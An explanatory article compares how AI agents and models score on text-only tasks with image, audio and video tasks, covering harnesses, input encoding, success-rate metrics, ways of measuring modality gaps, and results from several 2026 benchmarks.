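# How AI agents perform on text-only tasks compared with image, audio and video tasks

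## Agents, modalities and harnesses

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and reading their results. Unlike a simple chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent can open a web page, click a button, run a program, check what changed and continue from there. Many of the jobs people give agents involve more than text, such as a chart in a report, a recorded meeting or a tutorial video. Researchers call the form in which information reaches a model a modality, and they call a task multimodal when it supplies information in at least one form other than text. Agents often score lower on multimodal tasks than on text-only tasks. The size of the gap depends on the model, the kind of input and, more than newcomers expect, the software that connects the model to its task.

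### The agent loop

Suppose a web page shows a bar chart of monthly sales above a form with a Save button and an empty field for the March figure. A user asks an agent to copy that figure from the chart into the form.

The software around the model first sends it the request and some representation of the page, which together form the first observation. The model then reasons, usually by writing intermediate text about which bar belongs to March, where its top falls against the vertical axis, and which field needs the number. It then acts by producing a command such as `fill('21', '470')`, meaning "put 470 into element 21". Because the model can't operate the browser directly, a program parses the command, carries it out, and sends back the updated page, with 470 in the field. That second observation starts another round, in which the model issues a click on Save, and the loop continues until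 the model signals that the task is finished or reaches a limit.

Whether an agent can detect a mistake depends on where in this loop it occurs. If a click misses the Save button, the next observation shows an unsaved form and the agent can try again. If the model reads the March bar as 420 instead of 470, the form accepts 420, the page confirms the save, and nothing later reveals the error unless the agent checks the chart again.

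An agent also observes only what its actions bring into view. *VIALS-AA* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis' version of a test in which models interpret scientific images, includes a step-by-step record of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra estimating a protein's weight from its position in a picture of a gel. The agent checked the image's size, opened it, made a copy at four times the size, opened the copy and then wrote its answer. The model couldn't see the enlarged copy until it opened the file, so looking closely took two actions.

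### How each form of input reaches a model

A language model computes with vectors, which are long lists of numbers, so every input has to become a sequence of vectors before the model can use it.

Text takes the fewest steps to reach the model. Software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector for each. The tokens preserve the original characters exactly. Information is lost earlier, when someone converts a page or document into text and drops the layout, the colours and the content of any pictures.

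For images, most systems cut the picture into small squares called patches. A picture H pixels high and W pixels wide, cut into squares P pixels on a side, gives HW/P² patches. With P = 14, a picture of 1,120 by 1,120 pixels gives 80 × 80 = 6,400 patches. An encoder, a neural network trained on large numbers of images, turns the patches into vectors, and each vector can include information from surrounding patches as well as its own. A further layer converts these vectors to the size that the language model uses, and often merges neighbouring vectors to save space. Merging two-by-two blocks would leave 1,600 vectors in this example. The language model then processes the vectors in one sequence with the text. Images take up input space as text does, and the cloud company Vercel notes in its developer documentation (*GPT-6 Astra*) that they count as input tokens.

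An image can lose detail at two points on this route. Software often shrinks a large image before encoding it, and reducing a screenshot to half its width shrinks 12-pixel-high letters to 6 pixels. The encoder then summarises each patch in a fixed quantity of numbers, which may preserve the presence of a bar chart better than the exact height of its third bar. A few models skip the separate encoder. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) describes the Google model, which is small enough to run on a laptop, as "encoder-free".

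Audio can reach a model in two ways. In the first, a speech-recognition program writes a transcript, which the model receives as ordinary text. A plain transcript omits tone of voice, music and background noise, and often the speaker's identity. If the program gets a name wrong, nothing in the transcript marks the error. In the second, software splits the recording into very short windows and measures the energy at each pitch in each window. An audio encoder then turns these measurements into vectors, much as an image encoder does with an image. The vectors can preserve tone and noise, but they make the input longer. At 25 vectors a second, an hour of sound becomes 90,000 vectors, several times as many as a transcript of the same hour would need.

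Video inputs are the largest. Ten minutes at 30 frames a second is 18,000 images, so systems encode only a selection of frames, and the selection methods vary considerably. Systems add the soundtrack as a transcript or as encoded audio, or leave it out. Events between the selected frames never reach the model, which affects fast movement most.

The way an agent examines a video can change its answer. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 300 tasks on imitation websites, includes a task that asks whether a video about Zener diodes, a type of electronic component, shows any soldering. An agent running the model Qwen3.6-27B requested a transcript, which never mentions soldering, and then ten evenly spaced frames, two of which show a soldering iron. The transcript alone would have suggested that the answer was no. The frames could also have missed the soldering,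 because the two that show the iron are about 16 seconds apart and a shorter shot of it might have fallen between them.

### What current models accept

Native input means image, audio or video that goes directly to a model built to accept it, with no conversion to text first. As of autumn 2026, nearly every leading model takes images natively, but developers differ on whether their models take audio and video this way.

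Anthropic's *Models overview* lists text and images as inputs, and text as the only output, for all current Claude models up to and including Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* also lists text and images for that model, and marks audio and video "Not supported". Its November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, seems to have the same limits, but the evidence is second-hand. *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in the software directory TrustList, lists text and image input, text output, and no audio or video.

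Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card*, from May 2026, lists text, images, audio and video files. TrustList's entry for the newer *Gemini 4 Neon* cites Google's own models page for the same four forms plus PDF documents. Other Gemini 4 models may not handle all of these, since Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* page lists only text and images for that model.

An agent built on Claude or GPT-6 Astra can work with a recording if other software first transcribes the speech or extracts the frames. Its score on an audio task then depends on the quality of both the transcription program and the model.

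### The harness

That other software is part of the harness, which is everything around a model that supplies its inputs, tools, memory and limits and carries out its actions. Some researchers call it a scaffold. Developers build and revise it separately from the model. For instance, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes an update to the harness of its coding agent, Codex, released with the new model to make it faster at operating a computer.

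The input format is the part that matters most for comparisons between modalities. Take the sales page again. One harness might present it as an accessibility tree, a text listing of the buttons, fields and labels on a screen or web page. Browsers maintain such listings chiefly for the screen-reading programs that blind people use. In simplified form:

```
[12] heading "Sales report"
[15] image "Monthly sales, January to June"
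[21] textbox "March sales" (empty)
[23] button "Save"
```

This listing makes the form easy to use because each element has a name and a number, so the agent can click exactly the right one with `click('23')`. However, the listing includes only the chart's caption, so the agent cannot work out the March figure unless the page also gives the chart's values in a text description.

A second harness might send a screenshot, which shows the bars, their colours and the scale of the axis. The model then has to read the height of a bar from pixels and locate the Save button, perhaps by giving coordinates such as 640 across and 512 down. The same model therefore faces a different problem on the same page, depending on the harness. Many real harnesses combine the formats. WebArena-Pro makes both available for every page, so that text-only and image-reading agents can attempt the same tasks. The simplest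 agent that Kerboua and colleagues tested receives the tree and a screenshot with numbered marks drawn by software over the page's elements. The marks let the model name an element in the picture without working out its coordinates.

An agent's tools determine how it can get material it has not yet received. In WebArena-Pro, audio and video files appear as entries in the accessibility tree, and the agent decides whether to open them. Most agents have two commands for opening them. `transcribe()` returns the speech from a chosen part of a recording as text, and `extract_frames()` returns a chosen number of evenly spaced stills. Models that accept audio and video natively can instead have `listen()` and `watch()`, which deliver the recording itself. An agent that never calls any of these commands answers from titles and thumbnails.

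Memory is whatever the harness carries forward from earlier rounds. A model retains nothing between calls, so the harness must send the history again each time. Because screenshots take up a lot of space, some harnesses delete old ones or replace them with a summary. An agent that looked at the chart ten steps ago may then have only its own note that March was 470, without the screenshot that would show whether the note is wrong.

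Limits on steps and tokens restrict how much work an agent can do on a task. Kerboua and colleagues allow 50 browser actions per task, and their simplest harness caps each step at 40,000 tokens. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a context window, the most text and other input it can handle at once, of 1,050,000 tokens. An agent that stays well within a limit on a text task may reach it on a multimodal one, where each zoom or replay uses an action and each picture uses tokens. Kerboua and colleagues note that agents with the same 50 steps still differ in how many tokens they use and how often they observe the page, so they do not attribute differences in score to the model or the harness alone.

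### Success rates and repeated runs

The usual score for an agent is its success rate, the share of tasks it completes according to the benchmark's grader. The grader may be a few lines of code or another language model, and WebArena-Pro uses both. Each task comes with a short list of criteria written by people. Some concern actions (the agent opened a certain conversation) and others outcomes (a file with a certain name exists and contains a certain sentence). Three kinds of grader can check them:

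- Deterministic graders query the website's database or search the agent's final answer for a required string.
- Heuristic graders look for patterns in the addresses the agent visited and the actions it took.
- A language model reads the record of the run and judges whether it meets the criterion.

When a criterion has one unambiguous correct result, the deterministic check decides whether it is met. For other criteria, the graders run in that order, and a pass from any of them is enough, so a correct but unexpected solution can still pass. Kerboua and colleagues chose Qwen 3.6 27B as the judge because it agrees with human annotators nearly as well as more expensive models do. It is also one of the models being tested, which matters wherever its verdict decides the result.

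A task counts as a success only if every criterion passes, and a criterion that depends on a failed one also fails. This makes the score easy to interpret, but it does not show why an agent failed. On the sales page, an agent that misread the chart would score zero, as would one that read it perfectly but never pressed Save. Kerboua and colleagues therefore also report the fraction of criteria passed, which gives partial credit.

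Chance enters as well. Models normally choose each token partly at random, so the same agent can solve a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. Researchers respond by running each task several times, and then they have to decide what to count. Suppose an agent solves a given task with probability p on each independent attempt. Over k attempts,

- the probability of solving it at least once, written pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k;
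- the probability of solving it every time, written pass^k, is p^k.

Two agents that both average 70% can score differently over three attempts. An agent that solves the same 70% of tasks every time and always fails the rest scores 70% on both pass@3 and pass^3. An agent with a 70% chance of solving each task on each attempt scores about 97% on pass@3 and about 34% on pass^3. Pass@k is better for testing whether an agent can do a task at all, and pass^k for testing whether it can do so reliably. Artificial Analysis runs each of the 161 tasks in VIALS-AA three times and counts only those that a model answers correctly all three times, on the grounds that scientists cannot rely on a result that changes between runs.

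The number of tasks also limits precision, and multimodal tasks are often the smaller group. WebArena-Pro has 221 tasks that need only text and still images, and 79 that need audio or video. If an agent's true success rate were 50% on both groups, the standard error of a single run would be about 3.4 percentage points for the larger group and 5.6 for the smaller. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies by chance, depending on which tasks are chosen and how each attempt goes. A difference of five points between the two groups could easily come from chance.

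## Three ways to compare text-only and multimodal performance

An agent's scores on text and multimodal tasks may differ by chance, or because the tasks differ in difficulty, length, subject or grading. How much these task differences distort the result depends on how researchers set up the comparison. Three set-ups are common, and researchers call the result of each a "gap".

| Comparison | What stays the same | What can still differ |
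|---|---|---|
| Scores on different benchmarks | At most the model | Subject, difficulty and length of the tasks, grader, harness |
| Text and visual questions in one benchmark | Model, harness and usually the grader | Subject and difficulty of the questions, and the steps needed to find the material |
| The same problem in two forms | Model, problem, correct answer and grader | Whatever the conversion adds or drops, and any tools or actions that change with the form |

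### Scores on different benchmarks

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, is the widest comparison across benchmarks. A score of 60% on a coding test is not equivalent to 60% on a web-browsing test, so METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, used the time tasks take people as a common scale. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. This measures the difficulty of tasks the agent can manage, and the agent may finish them much faster than a person would.

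The method assumes that an agent's chance of success falls with the length of the task along a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's own software tasks β averages about 0.6, so each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8. An agent with a one-hour horizon would complete about 65% of half-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks. For multiple-choice tests, METR adds a correction for lucky guesses.

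METR applied this curve to published scores from nine benchmarks. If a benchmark had results for individual tasks or difficulty levels, METR estimated both h and β from them. If it had only an overall percentage, as OSWorld did, METR assumed β = 0.6 and searched for the horizon that would reproduce the score. METR warns that this shortcut can be very inaccurate when the horizon is far from the typical length of the benchmark's tasks.

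The best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on software, mathematics and science questions, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons on two computer-use benchmarks, OSWorld and WebArena, were 40 to 100 times shorter, or a couple of minutes. They were growing at a similar rate but were about two years behind those in the other domains.

Poor vision may have lowered the OSWorld scores, but a comparison across benchmarks can't show by how much. OSWorld agents operate a desktop from screenshots, and the OSWorld paper found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of a sample of 550 failures. But the horizon was about as short on WebArena, which sets tasks on imitation websites and supplies the content of each page as text, so misread images can't explain the failures there. METR suggests poor tools as one possible cause of the short horizons, and acknowledges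 that click errors might not account for the WebArena result.

The human times were also measured in different ways. METR paid professionals to attempt most of its software tasks, and thinks their times probably overstate what an expert would need because they had little context for each task. For OSWorld it used the length of demonstrations, adjusted for the 72% of tasks that people completed, and for WebArena it used times from recorded sessions. Someone demonstrating a familiar task probably works faster than a professional attempting one for the first time, which would make the computer-use horizons look shorter than they should. The public leaderboards also mix harnesses, and some OSWorld entries add a second model to locate items on the screen.

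There is no newer estimate of the same kind. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, last updated in May 2026, mainly covers software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and still refers readers to the 2025 study for other domains. Even the software half of the ratio has become hard to measure. METR calls results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its enlarged suite that last eight hours or more.

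The best recent evidence on longer computer work is *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 tasks from the XLANG Lab and collaborators. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the original, but fully completes only 20.6% of the new tasks.

If we assume that every task has its benchmark's median length and that β is 0.6, METR's formula gives a rough horizon of 13 minutes for the first score and 20 minutes for the second. Both are several times the 2025 figure. The leaderboard site Steel.dev lists a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, at 41.7% full completion, which would imply a horizon of about an hour, although Anthropic changed some of the tasks and grading for that run.

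A single time horizon may not describe these agents well. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks that take people under 45 minutes and none that take over 163 minutes, so task length matters. But of the tasks that people finish in under half an hour, only 11.1% were easy for agents, and 44.4% were hard. For example, people can easily close a moving pop-up, but an agent that works from occasional screenshots clicks where the pop-up used to be. The XLANG Lab team concludes that trends from software tasks carry over only partially to general computer use.

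None of this isolates how much working from images lowers performance. Every model in the main runs received screenshots, so there is no text-only condition for comparison, and the team attributes most failures to lost instructions, missed updates and skipped checks. Much "computer use" work also needs little vision. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the original OSWorld and found that about 15% of tasks need only a terminal, where the agent types commands and reads text, and that scripts can replace much of the clicking in another 30%. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and programming interfaces.

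### Text and visual questions in one benchmark

Comparing questions within one benchmark removes some of these problems, because the same agent answers both sets under the same rules. An early example is *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether agents could reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Some questions required reading text output, such as a model's test accuracy after ten rounds of training. Others required reading a figure, such as a plot of kitchen air quality showing the correlation between humidity and gas levels. On the easy level, the agent received the output of a successful run and only had to find the answers.

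With OpenAI's GPT-4o as its model, the agent scored 87.88% on written questions and 59.26% on vision questions. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, it scored 81.81% and 37.78%. These scores are out of date, since later agents with a different harness have done far better on the benchmark, but they still illustrate what such a comparison can and can't establish.

Part of the difference arose before any model looked at an image. Siegel and colleagues report that written answers often appeared directly in the terminal output, whereas agents facing several output files sometimes couldn't find the right figure or took the answer from the wrong one. The main model also couldn't view figures itself, so it used a tool to send an image and a question to a vision model, which replied in text. A wrong answer could therefore come from a failed search, a badly worded question, or a misread plot.

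The text and vision questions also came from different kinds of paper. Across the whole benchmark, 25 computer-science papers had only text questions and 9 had only vision questions, compared with 11 and 35 in medicine and social science combined. Agents did much better on projects written in Python, which is common in computer science, than on those written in R, partly because R projects often produce a complete PDF manuscript that the agent has to search. Some of the agents' apparent difficulty with vision would therefore be difficulty with R output.

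A newer example has the same weakness. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SciMIF*, tested whether models follow instructions in scientific questions, such as giving a result in a certain unit or listing the steps of an analysis. These are single answers rather than agent tasks, and the score is the share of individual requirements met, so a wrong answer in the right format can do well. In the three disciplines that include images, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored lower on the multimodal questions each time:

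| Discipline | Text only | Multimodal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 87.92% | 64.67% | 23.25 points |
| Materials science | 90.16% | 85.50% | 4.66 points |
| Physics | 83.76% | 74.49% | 9.27 points |

The differences are consistently in the same direction, which is some evidence that images make instructions harder to follow, but their sizes are harder to interpret. Geography combines calculations and reasoning about the Earth with tasks on working out where a photograph was taken, and almost anyone would find it hard to give a full address from a photograph. Shen and colleagues also processed the images to make them cheaper to send, which may have removed detail.

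Their own results show how much the choice of questions matters. Within materials science, GPT-5.2 scored 96.28% on questions from one source dataset and 63.92% on questions from another. That 32-point difference is larger than any of the three differences between text and images. Its lowest score was on predicting the properties of materials, well below the 86.47% it scored on a dataset built around images from materials analysis.

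### Gaps, retained shares and error ratios

Even when the questions are comparable, the size of a difference depends on how one expresses it. If T is the percentage correct with text and V the percentage correct with images, there are three simple measures:

- The modality gap is T − V, in percentage points.
- The retained share is V / T, the fraction of the text score that survives.
- The error ratio is (100 − V) / (100 − T), the number of errors with images for each error with text, given equal numbers of questions.

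The CORE-Bench scores give different answers on each:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions correct | 87.88% | 81.81% |
| Vision questions correct | 59.26% | 37.78% |
| Modality gap | 28.6 points | 44.0 points |
| Retained share | 67% | 46% |
| Error ratio | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Measured by the gap or the retained share, GPT-4o-mini has a much worse problem with vision than the larger model. The error ratio suggests instead that vision questions are equally troublesome for both models, and that GPT-4o-mini makes more mistakes of every kind.

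The arithmetic is correct in each case, but the measures suit different accounts of how errors arise. Suppose a vision question is a written question with one extra step, reading the figure, which succeeds independently with probability q. Then V = qT, and the retained share is an estimate of q. GPT-4o would then read the figure successfully 67% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 46%, so the smaller model would be worse at reading figures. Now suppose instead that a vision question resembles several written questions in a row, each with the same chance of a slip. While slips are rare, the error rate on vision questions would be roughly the error rate on written questions times the number of steps, so the error ratio would be about the same for both models. The CORE-Bench scores alone aren't enough to tell which account is right.

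The match between the two error ratios may also be partly luck. The percentages fit a test set of 33 written and 45 vision questions, each attempted in three runs. If that is right, GPT-4o made only 12 errors in 99 attempts at written questions. Three more errors would have lowered its ratio from 3.4 to 2.7. When the text score is high, a few errors can change the ratio a lot because it is calculated by dividing by a small text error rate.

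High scores also distort the gap. A model that gets 99% with text and 97% with images makes three times as many errors with images, even though the gap is only two points and the retained share is 98%. That difference matters to anyone who runs the model on thousands of invoices. Once text scores are close to 100%, they can barely rise, so any further progress on images narrows the gap, even if the models are improving just as fast at harder text problems that the benchmark doesn't include.

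Faulty tasks can also lower the maximum score on one benchmark. Epoch AI judged about 10% of the original OSWorld tasks to have errors serious enough to make them invalid. An agent that solves 95% of valid tasks in both modalities would score 95% on a text benchmark with no faulty tasks, but 85.5% on a visual benchmark where 10% of tasks are faulty and it fails all of those. The gap would be 9.5 points with no difference in ability.

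Unequal difficulty causes the most trouble, because its effect changes with the strength of the model. Suppose the visual questions are harder for reasons unrelated to vision, by an amount that divides every model's odds of success by five. For four models of different strength, the scores would be:

| Text score | Visual score | Modality gap | Retained share | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
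| 99% | 95.2% | 3.8 points | 96% | 4.8 |
| 88% | 59.5% | 28.5 points | 68% | 3.4 |
| 50% | 16.7% | 33.3 points | 33% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 2.2% | 7.8 points | 22% | 1.1 |

All four models face the same extra difficulty, and none is especially weak at vision. Still, as the models get stronger, the gap rises and then falls, while the retained share and the error ratio both climb. Someone who tracked only the gap over several model generations might mistakenly conclude that vision first fell behind and then caught up. The 88% row nearly matches GPT-4o's actual results on CORE-Bench, so harder questions could in principle account for GPT-4o's entire gap.

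Publishing both raw scores lets readers calculate whichever measure they need, but it doesn't show how hard the visual questions would have been as text.

### The same problem in two forms

In a matched comparison, researchers give the same model the same problem in two forms and change nothing else. For example, they might supply a table once as text and once as an image. If the model scores lower on the image, harder questions can't be the reason.

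Converting a task between text and images can also change how much the model has to do. A picture of a printed table contains the same words and numbers as the text version, but a bar chart shows values as bar heights. If the text version of a sales chart reads "March: 470", whoever wrote it has already read the bar, while a model given the picture has to read it itself. Such a test measures how much having to read the chart affects performance, which may be what a user wants to know, but it doesn't compare equivalent inputs.

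Agents are also harder to compare because changing what they see often changes what they can do. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier comparisons of screen-based and command-based agents differed in their tasks, starting states, checks and permitted actions. The researchers built 440 desktop tasks across 18 applications and kept the goals, starting states and final checks the same for both groups of agents. One group could only view and operate the screen, while the other could only issue text commands through prepared "skills" for each application.

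The best screen-only agent completed 59.1% of the tasks and the best command-line agent 48.2%, a modality gap of −10.9 points. Zhou and colleagues then added missing skills, using the benchmark's checks as a guide, and the command-line result rose to 69.3%. This changed the gap to +10.2 points, although the screen-only score and the models' ability to see were the same as before. Because the checks guided the choice of skills, 69.3% may overstate how well a command-line agent would do on unfamiliar tasks. Even so, much of the original deficit came from commands that the agents didn't have.

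*OpenComputer* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 343 tasks suited to both the screen and the command line. The model completed 73.0% of them through the screen, averaging 622 seconds per task, and 67.2% through the command line, averaging 141 seconds. The command-line runs used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, so the 5.8-point difference reflects a change of harness as well as modality.

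## The same content given as text and as an image

Matched tests are easiest to build for single questions, which involve no tools or actions. Researchers turn some or all of a question's words into pictures and compare a model's scores on the two versions. (The same method works for speech, with a recording in place of the picture.) Three large studies from 2026 made this comparison and found lower scores with images for nearly every model, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the model, how the researchers made the pictures, and how much the model reasons before it answers.

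### One question in several versions

One multiple-choice question in *VISTA-Bench*, by Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), asks what Van den Haag, a defender of capital punishment, says outweighs the actual costs of the death penalty. The options are (A) equality, (B) morality, (C) deterrence and (D) justice, and the answer is D.

In the text version, the model receives the question and options as text tokens. In the image version, it receives an 800-pixel-wide image of the same words in 48-point Times New Roman, plus a short typed instruction to read the image and reply with one letter. The model then has to recognize the words in the image before it can use anything it learned about Van den Haag in training.

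The picture changes several things at once. It makes the input longer, it passes through the image encoder, and the lettering may be hard to read. Further versions of a question help to separate these effects:

| Version | What it adds to plain text | Explanation it can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Original text plus blank images | Extra input with nothing in it | The input is simply longer |
| Words shown as a picture of text | Reading letters from pixels | The picture means something different from the word |
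| Photographs or drawings in place of words | Recognising objects and scenes | The lettering is too small or ornate to read |

In the last version, a model can recognize a picture correctly and still choose the wrong answer. Suppose a picture of a pair of scales replaces the word "justice" in option D. Scales could just as well stand for equality, which is option A.

### Text shown as an image

VISTA-Bench has 1,500 questions, and Liu and colleagues tested more than 30 models on them. A third are knowledge questions like the one above. The others also come with a photograph or diagram, which the model receives in both versions, so only the form of the question changes. In this selection of results, a number followed by B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets:

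| Model | Text | Same text as an image | Modality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.9% | 80.3% | 1.6 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 79.6% | 75.5% | 4.1 points |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 71.9% | 58.2% | 13.7 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.5% | 57.8% | 11.7 points |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 61.9% | 61.6% | 0.3 points |
| NEO-9B | 59.5% | 28.5% | 31.0 points |

Model size doesn't predict the gap. A model with 7 billion parameters lost almost nothing, while one with 241 billion lost nearly 14 points. NEO-9B seems to have read very little from the images, since its score with them is only slightly above the 25.8% expected from guessing on the multiple-choice questions. The GPT-5.2 result needs some caution because its text score is barely above the 67.2% of a model with 9 billion parameters, so the test may not have shown GPT-5.2's full ability.

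Font and type size account for part of these gaps. Of the 1,500 pictures, 562 use 9-point type and 479 use Brush Script, a font that imitates handwriting. The gap for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking was 3.1 points overall, but 7.7 points on 9-point type and 9.2 points on Brush Script, and it almost disappeared with larger type or standard fonts. Liu and colleagues also rendered MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions in 57 subjects, as images. The large open model Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.1% from text and 91.1% from images with 32-point type. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, found that font alone can change accuracy by up to 47 points. Results from a test that uses only one font may therefore depend more on that font than on the use of images.

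Another way to check how much of the loss comes from misread letters is to turn the images back into text with a text-recognition program. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 59.1% on the original text and 52.3% on the images. When PaddleOCR-VL first converted the images to text, the model's score rose to 56.0%, which recovers a little over half the loss.

Results on mathematics problems are similarly uneven. *VisTIRA* (2026) reports a 6-point gap between text and image for GPT-5 on 5,000 problems, but only 1 to 2 points for two small Qwen3-VL models on a subset of 814.

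### Pictures in place of words

*TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) left most of each MMLU question as text and replaced individual words with pictures. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash chose words and phrases that a picture could show, mostly concrete things, and an image generator drew them. Questions were kept only if Gemini 2.0 Flash answered the full text correctly and failed without the chosen words, which shows that the words matter. The model also had to answer correctly when a short caption replaced each picture, which shows that the pictures carry enough information.

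This left 1,516 questions with 6,946 pictures, or about 4.6 per question. In one question, pictures replace the words "cards", "aces" and "gas tank". Of the 42 models Hua and colleagues tested, 11 solved that question as text but failed it with the pictures. Across the whole set, every model did worse with pictures. The gap averaged 19.6 points and ranged from 4.2 for Gemini 3 Flash to 47.4 for the older open model InternVL2-8B.

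Hua and colleagues ran the other two versions on nine of the models. These five show the main patterns (rounding shifts some differences by 0.1 points):

| Model | Text | Text plus blank images | Words as pictures of text | Words as natural pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4% | 98.3% | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0% | 98.1% | 97.6% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.5% | 93.5% | 91.7% | 88.4% |
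| Qwen3-VL-4B | 70.7% | 71.4% | 69.0% | 52.3% |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 71.0% | 70.2% | 31.5% | 30.1% |

The blank images were the same size as the real ones and took up the same number of tokens. They changed accuracy by at most one point for any of the nine models, so longer inputs don't explain the gap. Because the blank images came before the question, they don't test whether pictures lower accuracy by interrupting a sentence. The rendered words are a better test of this because they appear in the middle of the sentence, exactly where the natural pictures go. They lowered accuracy by less than a point for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1.

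For seven of the nine models, 72% to 95% of the gap appeared only when natural pictures replaced the rendered words, so their main difficulty was recognising what a picture depicts. LLaVA-OV-7B looks like an exception because its accuracy on rendered text was already close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which left little room for a further drop on natural pictures.

The gap also grows with the number of pictures, from 13.5 points in questions with one replacement to about 20 in questions with more. With blank images, it stays close to zero regardless of their number. This suggests that each picture adds some risk, although the groups contain different questions and may differ in other ways. The gap grows much more slowly than it would if every picture independently had a 13.5% chance of spoiling the answer, since five pictures would then spoil about half the answers.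 The deletion filter may be one reason. A question with one replaced word passes the filter only if that word is essential, but a question with six can pass even if some of them are incidental.

Among the strongest models, Gemini 3 Flash has the smallest gap between text and pictures, partly because its text score is lower. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have gaps of about 6 points, but both answer more questions correctly with pictures than Gemini 3 Flash does, at 92.6% and 91.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 makes more than four times as many mistakes with pictures as with text, and Gemini 3 Flash makes about one and a half times as many.

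Models trained to reason at length before answering had an average gap of 10.1 points, compared with 25.5 for the others. Reasoning models also tend to be newer and stronger, which could explain some of the difference. In a fairer comparison, between two versions of the same model, Qwen3-VL-4B had a gap of 18.4 points and its "Thinking" version had a gap of 10.9. Asking ordinary models to work step by step didn't reliably reduce the gap.

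### Could the pictures be ambiguous?

Hua and colleagues accept that a picture can never be fully equivalent to a word, since "dog" covers all dogs and a picture shows a particular one. They argue that the pictures are still clear enough for the test. Their most direct evidence is the caption filter, which kept only questions that a fairly old model answered correctly after turning the pictures back into words.

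But that model saw the surrounding question and came from the same Gemini family as the image generator. To check whether this mattered, Hua and colleagues repeated the deletion and caption filters with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The ranking of nine models stayed the same, so it seems robust, but the gap grew for eight of them. Gemini 3 Flash's gap rose from 4.2 to 7.7 points, almost level with Claude Opus 4.6 at 8.1 and GPT-5.1 at 8.5, so the size of the smallest gaps seems to depend on which model does the filtering.

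Two people, one of them an author, also looked at 213 of the pictures and chose the intended meaning of each from four options. They were right 92.0% and 89.2% of the time. The wrong options were often easy to rule out, so this was easier than naming the picture unaided. But they didn't see the rest of the sentence, which would have helped.

If the unclear pictures were spread evenly, an 8% error rate would mean that about a third of the questions contain at least one picture that a person would misidentify, since each question has several. Many of those mistakes wouldn't change the answer, but the strongest models lose only 4 to 9 points, so ambiguity could explain much of their gap. It can't explain most of a 30- or 40-point loss, because Claude Opus 4.6 answered 92.6% of the questions correctly with the same pictures. Even allowing for lucky guesses, at most about a tenth of the questions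 can have been unanswerable.

Hua and colleagues had both generated pictures and pictures retrieved from a web collection for 376 questions. On these questions, models scored 4.6 points higher on average with the generated pictures, a difference about as large as the smallest gap in the study. The retrieved pictures often contained distracting details.

### Learning a task from examples

In *TwinICL*, Xue, Lu and colleagues (2026) avoided most of this ambiguity by using 12 plain shapes, such as hearts, circles and pentagons. They studied in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. In one text task, the first example is the list "rhombus, oval, triangle, square, hexagon" with the answer "oval". The next is "oval, circle, rectangle, hexagon, rhombus" with the answer "circle". After more examples, the model receives a new list and has to work out that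 the answer is the second shape. The image version shows drawings of the same shapes in the same order, and the answers remain text.

There are 38 such tasks, including counting, comparing and rearranging shapes. Xue and colleagues tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with between 4 and 35 billion parameters. With 16 examples, each model's average score across all tasks was 12 to 29 points lower with images than with text, and the mean gap was 20 points.

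The gaps on individual tasks show why a small gap isn't necessarily good news. These are the results for one of the models, Qwen3.5-27B:

| Task | Text | Images | Modality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the shapes | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0 points |
| Decide whether two neighbouring shapes match (average of six tasks) | 50.0% | 49.2% | 0.8 points |
| Reverse the third to fifth of seven shapes | 4.3% | 0.0% | 4.3 points |
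| Swap the last two of seven shapes | 99.3% | 0.0% | 99.3 points |

The first two gaps are nearly the same, but the model has mastered counting in both text and images, while it is only guessing about neighbouring shapes, a task with two possible answers. Using images can't lower a score that is already at chance. All six models scored close to 50% on most of the neighbour tasks in both forms. These tasks make up six of the ten in their group and help keep the group's average gap between −0.8 and 4.3 points, the smallest range of any group. The small gaps therefore don't show that models compare shapes in images almost as well as in text.

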